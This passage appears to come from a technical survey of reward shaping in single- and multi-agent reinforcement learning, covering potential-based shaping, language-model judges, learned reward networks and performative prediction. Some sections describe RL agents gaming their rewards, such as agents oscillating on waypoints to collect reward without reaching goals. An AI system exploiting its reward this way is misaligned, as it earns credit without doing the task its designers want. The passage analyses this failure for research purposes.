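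For HuRL, a forecast that is too low is safer than one that is too high. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bias is smaller if each state's forecast is no higher than the best value the agent would calculate by looking one step ahead from that state. The forecast is part of the reward that HuRL maximises, so an overestimate can draw the agent to a bad state. In UCBVI-Shaped, a high forecast leads the agent to investigate the state, which corrects the error, whereas a low forecast can prevent that visit.

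### When one wrong prediction removes the benefit

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) shows why the number of errors in a forecast doesn't determine how much it helps. An agent chooses repeatedly among A actions. The best action gives a reward of 1, and all the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. Suppose the forecast is 1 − Δ for every action. It is wrong only about the best action, but it gives no clue to which action that is, so the regret is still on the order of A/Δ, the same as without a forecast. If the single error is about one of the inferior actions instead, the regret can fall to about 1/Δ. With 100 actions, the regret can therefore differ by a factor of about 100 between two forecasts with one error each.

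Golowich and Moitra's theorem therefore requires the forecast to be a *distillation* of Q*, which means that in every state it doesn't underestimate the best action. Other errors matter only if they put an inferior action's forecast value at or above the best action's true value. They call the set of these state-action pairs the fooling set. The main term of the regret bound grows with the square root of the size of this set, not the number of all state-action pairs.

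A designer usually can't check this condition, so the method also protects the agent against arbitrary forecasts. In the single-state version, the agent ignores the forecast for a share λ of its steps and explores normally. After that, it moves each action's forecast into the range supported by that action's data, then picks the action with the highest adjusted forecast. The data can therefore correct a forecast that is too low, which the fixed cap in UCBVI-Shaped doesn't allow.

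This protection involves a tradeoff. For the full problem, the exploration cost under a good forecast shrinks as √λ, but the worst-case bound grows as 1/√λ. At λ = 0.01, a good forecast can make the exploration cost ten times lower, but a bad one can make the bound ten times worse, ignoring factors that depend on the episode length.

### A limit of a factor of two

Potential-based shaping can't make a large difference for one family of algorithms, however good the potential is. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, studied agents that maximise their average reward per step over an endless run. They measure a task's difficulty by the reward an agent must give up, compared with earning the maximum at every step, to get from one state to another under the policy that loses the least. The *maximum expected hitting cost* is this loss for the pair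 of states where it is largest. A known regret bound for UCRL2, an algorithm that plans with the most favourable model its data allow, grows in proportion to this maximum.

Suppose travelling from A to B costs 2.2 and returning costs 0.2. Making B's potential 1 higher than A's lowers the outward cost to 1.2 and raises the return cost to 1.2, so the maximum falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Shaping can't change the round-trip cost of 2.4, and the larger of the two one-way costs is always at least half the round-trip cost. The maximum can therefore fall by at most a factor of two. Undoing a shaping reward is itself shaping, so the maximum can also rise by at most a factor of two.

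The proof requires that the best average reward is below the maximum and that the shaped rewards stay within the range the algorithm expects, which a designer can't guarantee without knowing the task. The proof also concerns a bound for algorithms that already explore systematically, and Dai and Walter note that shaping may matter more for simpler learners, such as those that explore by occasional random moves. For an agent that wanders back and forth along a corridor, a potential that makes forward steps look better than backward ones can save most of the steps it would need to find the exit by chance.

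### Forecasts from the learner and from old data

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current estimate of the optimal value function as the potential. The optimal value function itself would make a good potential, but the agent doesn't know it while it is still learning. The potential is Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a), recalculated as the Q-values change, and adding it to an existing program takes one line of code. The paper proves that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential then converges to η/(1 + η) times V*, and the ranking of actions stays the same.

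In tests on 40 Atari games, this raised the median score from 45% to 60% of human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. For the game-by-game comparison, Adamczyk and colleagues tried six positive values of η and reported the best one for each game, which favors the method. The values ranged from 0.5 to 10, but the proof covers positive values only up to 0.005 at the discount factor they used.

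This potential contains no information that the agent doesn't already have, so it's less clear why it should help. For a simple method of learning state values, Adamczyk and colleagues show that adding the potential has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. At η = 2, which gave the best overall result, the learning rate would triple. The networks in the Atari tests learn by a different rule, but part of their gain may come from faster updates rather than better guidance.

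Recordings of other agents contain new information, but it can mislead if those agents could see something the learner can't. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk from recordings. The demonstrators knew which step size would keep them steady at each moment, and the learner doesn't. For the learner, the true value is 5.5 when it is stable and 5.0 when it isn't. Standard estimates from a skilled demonstrator's data are 10 for both states. Estimates from a clumsy demonstrator's data are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so using the clumsy demonstrator's estimates as a potential would penalise the robot for steadying itself. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

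Li and colleagues compute an upper limit on the value instead. They use the recorded outcome of an action for the share of cases in which the demonstrator chose it, and assume the best possible outcome for the rest. For an action taken a quarter of the time, with a recorded value of 4 and a best possible value of 10, the limit is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5. With several sets of recordings, they take the lowest limit for each state. For the robot, this gives 9.5 when stable and 9.0 when unstable. Both are too high by 4, so the difference of 0.5 between them is correct.

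Using these upper limits as potentials gives an exploring Q-learner a provably better regret bound. In simulated grids with wind that only the demonstrators could sense, agents shaped with ordinary estimates from the recordings learned slowly, because the potential kept steering them beside lava, a route that was safe only in calm weather. Agents shaped with the upper limits found the safe route sooner. In an empty grid, where the recordings contained little useful information, the upper limits gave no advantage.

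### What changes with several learners

These results all concern a single learner in a task whose rewards and transitions stay fixed. They also apply to a team that shares one reward if a central learner controls every agent, but they become weaker as the number of joint actions grows. With four agents and five actions each, the main term in the bound for UCBVI-Shaped is about 11 times as large as for one agent. If the agents learn separately, several of the results' assumptions fail.

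The most basic problem with using these methods with several agents is that they treat V* as a single fixed target, while an agent's optimal value changes as its partners learn. In Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game, a forecast of 0 for the meeting point is accurate while the agents still choose at random. But UCBVI-Shaped caps its value estimates at β times the forecast, so it would keep the meeting point at 0 even after the partner had learned to match, when matching earns 10. Similarly, a forecast distilled from Q* while a partner hunts hare can underestimate the best action once that partner switches to stag. HuRL removes the bias from its forecast by raising λ, but by then the early forecast may already have influenced what the partners learned.

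Visit counts also become unreliable when a partner changes its policy. If the agent visited a state 9,000 times before the change, its exploration bonus there stays small, and it has little incentive to explore again. UCRL2 has the same problem, since the time needed to travel between two states can depend on whether another agent blocks the way. The convergence proof for bootstrapped shaping also requires fixed rewards and transitions.

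Potentials from recordings can also be wrong when the learner's partner differs from the recorded one. Li and colleagues' upper limits on the value of a state allow for information that the demonstrator had and the learner lacks, which could include a partner's intentions. But Li and colleagues assume that the hidden influences follow the same probabilities during training as in the recordings. If a new partner cooperates more often than the recorded one did, a state's true value can exceed its upper limit.

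## Experiments with imperfect signals in teams

Researchers have knowingly trained teams on imperfect signals to see the effect on the team. An early experiment used a signal based on a plan that ignored the other agents, while in recent experiments the flaw is usually a language model's mistaken judgement.

### Agents with conflicting plans

In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), Devlin and Kudenko had two agents collect six flags from a grid of seven rooms. Each agent finishes when it reaches a goal square. Once both have finished, each receives a reward of 100 for every flag the pair has collected, and there is no other task reward. Each agent observes only its own position and the flags it has picked up itself.

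The potentials came from a planning program, which lists high-level steps such as "move to room A" and "take flag A". The potential rises by the same amount with each step of the plan, up to 600, the most the pair can earn. In a plan with nine steps, each step adds about 67. An agent that strays from its plan keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited, so it loses little by taking a detour.

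In the joint plan, one agent collects flags A and B, and the other collects C, D, E and F. With individual plans, each agent plans as if it were alone and sets out to collect all six. These plans conflict from the second flag onwards, because an agent can't collect a flag that the other has already taken. Each agent's potential is in effect a forecast in which its partner takes no flags.

Over 30 runs, pairs with the joint plan consistently learned to collect all six flags, and they did significantly better than pairs without it. In pairs with individual plans, one agent typically collected all six flags while the other walked straight to the goal. This took longer, and with γ = 0.99, every 30 extra steps cut the value of the final reward by about a quarter. Even so, these pairs did significantly better than pairs without shaping.

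Potential-based shaping doesn't rule out the better division of labour, but agents with conflicting plans rarely found it. Occasionally the idle agent learned to collect the last one or two flags in its partner's plan, while ignoring the first steps of its own.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies. A competitive task reward got both agents to collect flags, but each gave up after two or three because the next one was often missing. Every type of team did worse. Starting all Q-values at 600 instead of 0 made the agents explore more, and some pairs with individual plans then learned to divide the flags efficiently. They call the improvement for this group significant, although a footnote gives a p-value of 0.064, above their threshold of 0.05. With 12 flags, the extra exploration made training take so long that they completed only one run.

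The most informative remedy was to make the plans conflict less. The experiments compared pairs of agents whose plans covered six, five or four flags each, so the two plans shared six, four or two flags. Pairs with less overlap learned faster, and when Q-values started at 0, they also achieved a better final result.

Individual plans were less harmful with a third agent. With 12 flags and three agents, unshaped teams did significantly worse than they had with two agents, but teams with individual plans did not. The third agent started in the middle of the map, so most flags were clearly closest to one agent, and the agents typically learned to share the work even though the potentials still ignored teammates.

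### Language models that judge progress

Plan-based shaping needs someone to describe the task in a planner's formal language. A language model can judge progress from an ordinary description, but it makes mistakes. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured these mistakes for a single agent before the group applied the method to teams.

They showed a language model pairs of consecutive states and asked whether the move from one to the other was good. A second, smaller network then learned a score σ for each state from the answers. If a share p of the answers rank state b above state a, the score difference that best fits that pair alone is

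σ(b) − σ(a) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

When 90% of the language model's answers agree, the score difference is about 2.2. At 60% it is 0.4, and at an even split it is zero. The agent's reward for each step is the change in score, so it gets little or no reward where the answers are inconsistent. This protects against inconsistent answers, but if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, training pushes the score difference as far as it can in the wrong direction.

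In the grid tasks, an agent had to reach a goal behind zero, one or two locked doors. The table shows the share of 1,000 state pairs that each language model ranked correctly, and then the share that the score network ranked correctly after learning from that model.

| Language model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, then 77% | 54%, then 55% | 58%, then 66% |
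| Mixtral | 76%, then 89% | 65%, then 74% | 60%, then 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93%, then 98% | 89%, then 97% | 90%, then 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, then 100% | 98%, then 98% | 99%, then 99% |

The score network was often more accurate than the answers it learned from, probably because it averages over similar states. With the two stronger models, agents rewarded for changes in score learned faster and finished with higher returns than agents rewarded with the score itself. With the two weaker models and one query per pair, neither reward was enough for agents to learn the tasks with locked doors.

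In one case, rewarding changes in score gave worse results than using the score itself as the reward. This happened with the weaker language models in Hopper, a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. The prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in consecutive states, and the weaker ones ended up encouraging it to go ever faster.

#### Differences in score without the guarantee

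Lin and colleagues call their reward potential-based, but it lacks the discount factor and replaces the task reward, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the last state's score minus the first state's, so the agent aims to finish in the state with the highest score. If that score is wrong, there is no task reward to correct it.

With discounting, the agent can also gain reward by going back and forth. If one step raises the score by 1 and the step back lowers it by 1, then with γ = 0.99 the round trip is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and repeating it forever is worth about 0.5. A penalty of more than 0.005 per step outweighs that gain. The agents needed a step penalty or something similar to prevent such exploits. In a test with one locked door, the reward based on changes in score worked with a range of penalties, but many of the same penalties prevented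 learning when the agent received the score itself.

#### Errors added on purpose

In the same study, Lin and colleagues varied accuracy directly by adding random errors to correct rankings for the task with two locked doors, leaving 60% to 90% of the rankings right. They simulated between one and ten queries per pair. At 60% accuracy, the average return was about 0 with one query per pair and almost optimal with ten.

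Repetition helps so much because majority voting reduces the share of pairs ranked backwards. With one query at 60% accuracy, 40% of pairs are ranked backwards. With ten independent queries, the majority is right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and the remaining 20% are tied and give no reward. The score network then averages out more of the errors across similar states.

That calculation requires errors to be independent, but a real language model may repeat its mistakes. Mixtral's answers varied enough for repetition to help. In every environment where repetition was tested, asking five times per pair gave faster learning and higher returns than asking once.

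#### From one agent to a team

Lin, Shi and colleagues (*Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, 2025) address credit assignment in teams by using a language model to give each agent its own reward. They tested this with two agents in the Two-Switch and Victim-Rubble tasks, and with five agents in Pistonball, where each agent controls a piston and together they push a ball.

They also degraded the rankings to 70% and 80% accuracy, and compared one query per pair with four. At 70% accuracy, a single query ranks 30% of pairs backwards. With four independent queries, the majority is wrong for about 8% of pairs, and another 26% are tied. Lin's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), covers the work on single agents and teams. The thesis reports faster learning and higher returns than common baselines in both settings, even with significant ranking errors.

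The team version again has no discount factor and appears to replace the task reward. It also gives an agent zero reward whenever it stays still, whatever its teammates do. An agent's total reward can therefore depend on when it moved as well as on where the team started and finished. This could matter in tasks where an agent's most useful action is to wait, for example to let a teammate through a door.

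### Comparing teammates with each other

In *MARS-RA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the task reward and also ask a model which of two agents is contributing more to the team. The simulated robots see only through their own cameras. Depending on the task, two robots must pass through a doorway without colliding, three must herd sheep into another room, or four must collect all the balls in a room. The task reward is 1 for success and −1 for a collision or running out of time. Robots drop out when their batteries run down and rejoin later, so the size of the team changes.

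At each decision, a model that can read images compares the camera views of every pair of active robots. It compares each pair in both orders, because the order of the images can bias its answer. MARS-RA then finds the contribution scores that best fit all the comparisons and converts them into shares that add up to 1, which it uses as the robots' potentials. With two robots, a robot's best-fitting share is the fraction of comparisons it won, counting a tie as half a win.

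Suppose two robots start with equal shares, and the first then wins one comparison and ties the other. Its share rises to 0.75, so it receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.24, while its partner receives 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Even if these rewards come from a mistaken comparison, the mistake cancels along the path because MARS-RA uses a dynamic potential that ends at zero. The effects of changes in team size cancel in the same way. If one of four equal robots drops out, the share of each remaining robot rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Each receives a shaping reward of 0.08 without doing anything, but loses that gain later.

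Gemini-2.5-Pro made the comparisons used to train the agents in the table, with one query per ordered pair. The accuracy column shows how often the model's answers agreed with a detailed progress measure inside the simulator. The other columns show how often the trained teams succeeded with different weights on the shaping reward.

| Task | Robots | Comparison accuracy | Weight 0 | Weight 0.03 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
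|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a doorway | 2 | 63% | 2% | 35% | 52% | 40% |
| Herd sheep | 3 | 77% | 6% | 52% | 68% | 51% |
| Collect balls | 4 | 70% | 3% | 33% | 46% | 39% |

Without shaping, the teams almost never succeeded. Shaping with comparisons that were wrong about three times in ten raised the success rate to around half or more. A shaping weight of 5 did worse than a weight of 1, probably because errors that cancel over a whole episode still make individual rewards noisier. At a weight of 5, a change in share from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a reward of 1.2, more than the reward for completing the task.

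#### What repeated comparisons can correct

Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, which was right 72% of the time on average, and three small versions of Qwen3-VL, which were right 43% to 52% of the time. The model can also answer that two robots are tied, so picking one of the three answers at random would be right a third of the time. More accurate models led to more successful teams. Asking more often also helped, especially with the less accurate models.

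With K comparisons among n agents, the average error in the contribution scores provably shrinks in proportion to √(n log n/K). However, this error is measured against the model's own underlying preferences, which may be wrong about who contributed. The most common errors occurred when all the robots in a comparison faced a wall, and repeating the query can't supply information missing from the images.

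To test whether comparisons work better than direct ratings, the model in another version rated each robot's contribution from 0 to 1, and these ratings were used as potentials. This version's success rate swung widely during training and ended lower than that of MARS-RA, although it was fairly competitive at collecting balls. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game with clearer goals, it did about as well as MARS-RA on all five kitchens. The advantage of comparisons seems to depend on how hard it is to judge a contribution from a picture. Both versions used potential-based shaping, so the test did not measure how well a direct bonus would work.

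MARS-RA also did best among the methods tested in Pistonball with ten agents. In a final test, Wang and colleagues scanned a real room, trained two robots in a simulation of it, and had the physical robots enter through the doorway. The robots succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts. Training used the largest of the three Qwen3-VL models with 16 comparisons per decision. The model's accuracy in this room was 71%, compared with 48% in the main doorway test.

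### Noisy sensors with a single agent

An agent in a team has to deal with both an unreliable signal and teammates who keep changing. Experiments with a single agent can show the effect of the unreliable signal alone. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) and its extended version, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), computed a potential from uncertain evidence of an agent's progress on its task.

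A *reward machine* is a diagram of the stages of a task. In one grid world, an agent must visit locations A, B, C and D in order without stepping on a decoration. The machine has six stages: the start, one for each location reached, and one for failure. The agent's sensors sometimes misreport its location, so it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each stage. Each stage's potential is the number of stages in the machine minus the number of moves still needed to reach the final stage. The agent's potential is the average of the stages' potentials, weighted by its belief.

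For example, the potential is 6 − 4 = 2 at the start and 3 after visiting A. If the agent assigns a probability of 1 to having reached A, it receives a reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. If it assigns a probability of 0.65, the potential is 2.65 and the reward is 0.62. Weaker evidence leads to a smaller reward, as with the language-model scores.

The method can produce overconfident beliefs when errors are related. In one example from Parac and colleagues, an agent stands still and gets the same uncertain reading three times. The method treats each reading as new evidence, so the agent's belief that it has completed the first stage rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although the repeated readings add no information. In the example with four locations, the agent's potential would rise from 2.65 to 2.96. Parac and colleagues report that this overconfidence made little practical difference in their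 experiments.

These studies don't cleanly test the invariance theorem, because the agent's reward for completing the task also comes from its belief, and the final stage keeps a high potential instead of zero. But both studies trained agents with and without shaping at several noise levels, which shows how noise affects learning speed.

The 2024 study tested reward shaping on a task of collecting coffee and taking it to an office, with noise in the coffee, office and decoration sensors. Shaping reduced the episodes needed at every noise level and improved the final result. It helped more as noise increased. In the 2026 study, shaping again sped up learning, but by about the same amount whether the sensors were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

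The difference may come from how the agents learned the reward machine. In the 2024 study, agents often learned a faulty machine first. Shaping encouraged them to follow it, so they found its mistakes sooner and replaced it. In the 2026 study, agents collected more experience before learning a machine, and for the coffee task one attempt was enough. Shaping may therefore have helped more under noise in 2024 because agents corrected the machine faster, not because the potential works better when it is less accurate.

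The method also requires information about how reliable its sensors are. In the main experiments, the agent received correct probabilities for each reading. Parac and colleagues also tested sensors trained on examples, which were more reliable for some kinds of events than for others. With these sensors, even agents given a correct, hand-written reward machine did worse than in the main experiments. Teams guided by a language model face a similar problem, because they aren't given the probability that a particular judgement by the model is right.

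### The same prediction as a training loss

A designer who doesn't trust a forecast enough to base rewards on it could use it in an auxiliary prediction loss instead, which leaves the game's equilibria unchanged. In 2025, such a loss helped in one study of belief-based teams, but it hurt in almost all cases in another team study set in an open world.

The prediction loss can help or hurt the team because it adjusts the same weights as the task reward. Suppose the task reward would increase a weight by 0.2 and the prediction loss would reduce it by 0.5. If both count equally, the weight falls by 0.3, which is the wrong direction for the task. If the prediction loss counts a tenth as much, the weight rises by 0.15. When both objectives depend on the same features, the prediction loss speeds up learning. The team can therefore get worse at its task while its predictions become more accurate,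 and even correct predictions can do harm if they have little to do with the agents' decisions.

### Which experiments vary the quality of the signal

Comparing a new method with older ones can show that a flawed signal is useful. To measure how much the flaw matters, experimenters have to vary the signal's quality while keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Study | Agents | Source of the flaw | How signal quality varied |
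|---|---|---|---|
| Devlin and Kudenko | 2 | Plans that ignore the partner | Six, four or two flags in both plans |
| Lin and colleagues, single agent | 1 | Wrong rankings of states | Random errors, 60% to 90% accuracy |
| Lin and colleagues, teams | 2 or 5 | Wrong rankings of states | 70% or 80% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 to 4 | Wrong comparisons of agents | Five different models |
| Parać and colleagues and Parac and colleagues | 1 | Unreliable sensors | Several set levels of sensor noise |

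The main results for MARS-RA, like those for Overcooked and Pistonball, only compare methods. The MARS-RA test with five models varies accuracy, but the models may also differ in which mistakes they make and how often they repeat them. Wang and colleagues used the simulator's progress measure only for analysis. It could also have supplied an oracle signal, which would have shown how much the mistakes reduced performance.

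Among the team studies, only the one with degraded rankings set an error rate directly. Its errors were random, and random errors are the easiest to average out. Conflicting plans are closer to a forecaster with consistent errors, because each agent's potential is wrong about the same flags in every episode.

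## When the signal is learned alongside the agents

Designers often have no forecast when training starts, so they fit one to the agents' behaviour during training. The forecast's errors and the agents' behaviour then affect each other. The changing errors still cancel along each path if designers use the forecast as a dynamic potential, but not if they use it as a direct bonus or a replacement for the reward.

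### A loop of data, forecast and behaviour

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act under their current policies and generate data.
2. A learning program fits the forecast to those data.
3. The new forecast changes the agents' rewards.
4. The agents adapt to the new rewards, so the forecast no longer fits what they do.

Suppose two robots can each take a left or a right corridor, and they block each other if they choose the same one. A forecaster estimates the probability that the left corridor will be busy, and each robot gets a small penalty for entering the corridor predicted to be busier. In the first round, both go left. The forecaster is fitted to that round and predicts that the left corridor will be busy, so both go right. After the next fit, it predicts that the right corridor will be busy, so both go left again. Each prediction is wrong because both robots avoid the corridor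 predicted to be busier, even though the forecaster fits its latest data perfectly.

If the forecaster uses all the rounds so far, its estimate settles near 50%, because the robots go left whenever it is below 50% and right whenever it is above. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that, for many common learning methods, a model drawn at random from the sequence of fitted models is approximately stable, meaning that no single fixed model would predict the resulting data much better. But the two robots still choose the same corridor as each other in every round.

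In the stag hunt, a bonus based on a prediction could help make that prediction come true, and refitting strengthens this effect. Suppose each hunter expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p, the share of stag choices in the last batch of data, and gets a bonus of p for hunting stag. Each hunter then values stag at 4p + p = 5p and hare at 3. If p is 0.65, both hunt stag and the next fit gives p = 1. If p is 0.55, both hunt hare and the next fit gives p = 0. A small difference in the early data therefore determines whether they end up with 4 each or 3 each.

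Stored experience adds to the difficulty because its rewards may come from earlier versions of the reward model. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recalculates all stored rewards whenever the model changes. But in a multi-agent task, the stored moves would still reflect the other agents' old behavior.

### Learning a reward by ranking trajectories

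*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a team on a reward learned from the team's own trajectories. It adapts SORS, a single-agent method from *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021). A sparse task reward gives little guidance about individual steps, but it can show which of two trajectories went better. SORS trains a network to assign a reward to each step so that the better trajectory gets the higher total. As with Lin and colleagues' state scores, the difference between two totals determines the predicted probability that one trajectory is better than the other. Totals of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% probability that the first is better. Training adjusts the network to make the correct order more probable. The agent then learns from the network's reward alone until the next update.

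Memarian and colleagues considered using the learned reward as a potential, which would have kept the optimal policies unchanged. They replaced the reward instead, because a potential works like initial values, and a learner can unlearn their effect. They tested SORS on six simulated robot tasks in which the task reward arrived only every 20 steps. It learned faster than the standard algorithm in all six, and in five it did about as well as an agent with the original, undelayed reward.

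In ARMS, all agents share one policy network and one reward network. The reward network takes a single agent's current observation and outputs a reward for each action that agent could choose. It is trained on every agent's trajectories, so a larger team provides more data.

### What the equilibrium theorem requires

Two reward functions are *order-equivalent* if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way. Memarian and colleagues proved that order-equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies when transitions are deterministic, because each sequence of actions leads to one known trajectory and the agent only has to pick the highest-ranked one available.

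Abboud and Gal extend this to games by holding the other agents' policies fixed, as Devlin and Kudenko did for potential-based shaping. If every agent's learned reward is order-equivalent to its task reward, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria.

The theorem requires deterministic dynamics because a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how their averages compare. In the stag hunt, a hunter's task reward is 0, 3 or 4. A learned reward that assigns 0, 3 and 10 to the same outcomes keeps their order. If the partner's choice is certain, the best reply is the same under both rewards. But if the partner hunts stag half the time, hunting stag is worth 2 on average under the task reward and 5 under the learned one. Hunting hare is worth 3 under both, so the learned reward changes the best reply from hare to stag.

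The guarantee therefore requires the other agents to act deterministically too, so it doesn't cover equilibria in which they randomise. The original stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4. Under the learned reward, that probability becomes 3/10. Agents that explore at random during training also break the assumption.

Exact order equivalence is also demanding because it covers every pair of trajectories, including those the agents never produce. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. ARMS has a further problem because it ranks segments of 16 steps, while the task reward in the main experiments arrives every 20 steps. If segments start at random times, about a fifth of them contain no reward. When a segment does contain one, on average more than half of the steps that reward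 covers came before the segment began. The ranking can therefore credit an agent's current moves with reward that earlier moves earned.

### High reward but few goals reached

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles on 30% of the squares. Each agent walks to a goal and receives a new one when it arrives. A route planner marks waypoints along the path, and an agent receives a reward of 0.01 whenever it steps onto one. To make the task reward sparse, they gave agents the accumulated reward only at intervals.

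The experiments compared ARMS with two baselines, one with no shaping and one with a hand-made potential based on the distance to the goal. The table shows the waypoint reward accumulated during training, averaged over ten runs. All agents used independent PPO, a policy-gradient method in which each agent estimates values from its own observations.

| Agents | Steps between payments | No shaping | Hand-made potential | ARMS |
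|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

ARMS collected the most reward in every row. It had no advantage when the task reward arrived at every step, as one would expect from a method for filling in missing rewards.

However, these runs used a low exploration setting of 0.023, at which the trained agents almost never reached their goals. With 16 agents and independent PPO, Abboud and Gal measured a *throughput* (the number of goals the whole team reaches per step) of 0.002, or about one goal in every two 256-step episodes.

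As in the circling bicycle example, the agents had learned to collect reward without making progress. By stepping off a waypoint and back onto it, an agent could collect a small reward on every second step. Walking steadily along the path would have earned a reward on every step, so progress earned more task reward than oscillation. But early in training the agents often blocked each other and produced repetitive trajectories. A reward network can learn from such data that oscillating is better than being stuck, but the data provide little evidence about anything better than oscillating. The agents then optimise the learned reward and generate more of the same data.

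More exploration partly broke this loop. With the setting raised to 0.35, throughput for the 16 agents rose to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode for the whole team, though results varied widely (standard deviation 0.036). With 32 agents, throughput rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Throughput hardly changed, from 0.003 to 0.005, for eight agents trained with a centralised critic, which estimates values from information about the whole team. Abboud and Gal note that more exploration may lower the final accumulated reward even as it improves throughput, so accumulated reward is a poor measure of whether the agents are performing their task.

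The paper concludes that ARMS agents complete tasks more often than the baseline, but its throughput table covers only ARMS. The other agents may have oscillated too, since the waypoint reward reinforces oscillation with or without a learned reward. Without their throughput, we can't tell whether ARMS reduced or increased oscillation.

Results were more encouraging in tests on 50 new maps with the higher exploration setting. Sixteen ARMS agents had 1.96 collisions per step, compared with 2.88 without shaping and 2.96 with the hand-made potential. They also generally collected waypoint reward faster. But agents that oscillate out of each other's way could also score well on both measures.

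Abboud and Gal also show two sample trajectories to illustrate that the learned reward favours shorter paths. In their numbers, though, the shorter path has a total reward of 0.20 and the longer one 0.22. This may not matter much in practice, because the shorter path takes about seven steps and so still gives more reward per step, and the agent can start collecting reward for its next goal sooner. But if the totals are meant to rank the trajectories, as in the theorem, the order is wrong.

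### A separate reward network for each agent

Sharing a reward network is common. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trains separate policies on one shared reward model. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a reward online from preferences between trajectories and uses that reward to train both a centralised critic and the individual agents. It reports better results than existing methods on simulated robots and StarCraft battles.

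Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, instead gave each agent its own reward network, based only on that agent's observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent received its network's output as a direct bonus, on top of a hand-made shaping reward that all the compared methods used.

After 5,000 episodes, these agents had an average reward of −24.20, compared with −23.19 for independent PPO without the learned bonus. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.421), but with only three runs per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

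Akella also compared them with agents that had a centralised critic. These scored 1.92, and Akella concludes that learned shaping can't overcome the basic limits of decentralised training. But the centralised agents covered only 0.27 of the three landmarks on average, while the agents with their own reward networks covered 0.89 and the independent PPO agents 0.96. Akella defines the task reward as minus the distances to the landmarks, with a further deduction for collisions, so it can never be positive. The score of 1.92 must therefore include shaping rewards, and it doesn't show how well the agents did the task.

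### Forecasts that change what they predict

The loop also appears outside reinforcement learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can keep enough drivers at home that the road is clear. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would not change it.

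*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of what members of a group will do. The agents receive these forecasts as information, not as shaping rewards. In the paper's game, each agent has some money and can pay part of it to help prevent a disaster. If too few agents contribute, everyone risks losing their money.

Suppose ten agents have 100 each, contributing costs 20, and the group needs five contributors. If fewer than five contribute, each agent has a 40% chance of losing its 100. An agent that trusts the forecast contributes only if it expects exactly four others to contribute, because that is the only case in which its contribution determines whether the group reaches five.

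A forecast that five named agents will contribute is self-fulfilling. Each of the five expects four others to contribute and so contributes too, while the rest expect five contributors and keep their money. The ten agents end up with 90 each on average. A forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true, but it leaves them with an expected 60 each. Both forecasts are 100% accurate, so training a predictor for accuracy does not favor the better outcome.

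Retraining usually leads to the worse outcome, in which nobody contributes. If the predictor initially predicts that four agents will contribute, the other six each expect four others to contribute, so only those six contribute. The retrained predictor then predicts those six. Every agent now expects at least five others to contribute, so nobody does, and the predictor's next forecast is zero, which remains correct. Starting with any number other than four or five leads to zero contributors immediately.

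If every starting number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the chance of lasting cooperation is 1 in 11. With 100 agents and a threshold of 50, it is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of random starting forecasts in a fully connected group, the probability that cooperation falls to zero approaches 1 as the group grows.

A similar pattern appeared in simulations of 20 agents on a network, where each agent's outcome depends on its neighbours. A neural network trained for accuracy led to very low cooperation unless the threshold was only 20% or 30%. Training the neural network for the group's welfare raised cooperation but made the forecasts less accurate. It also required a model of how the agents make decisions, which a designer may not have.

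#### When agents can lose trust

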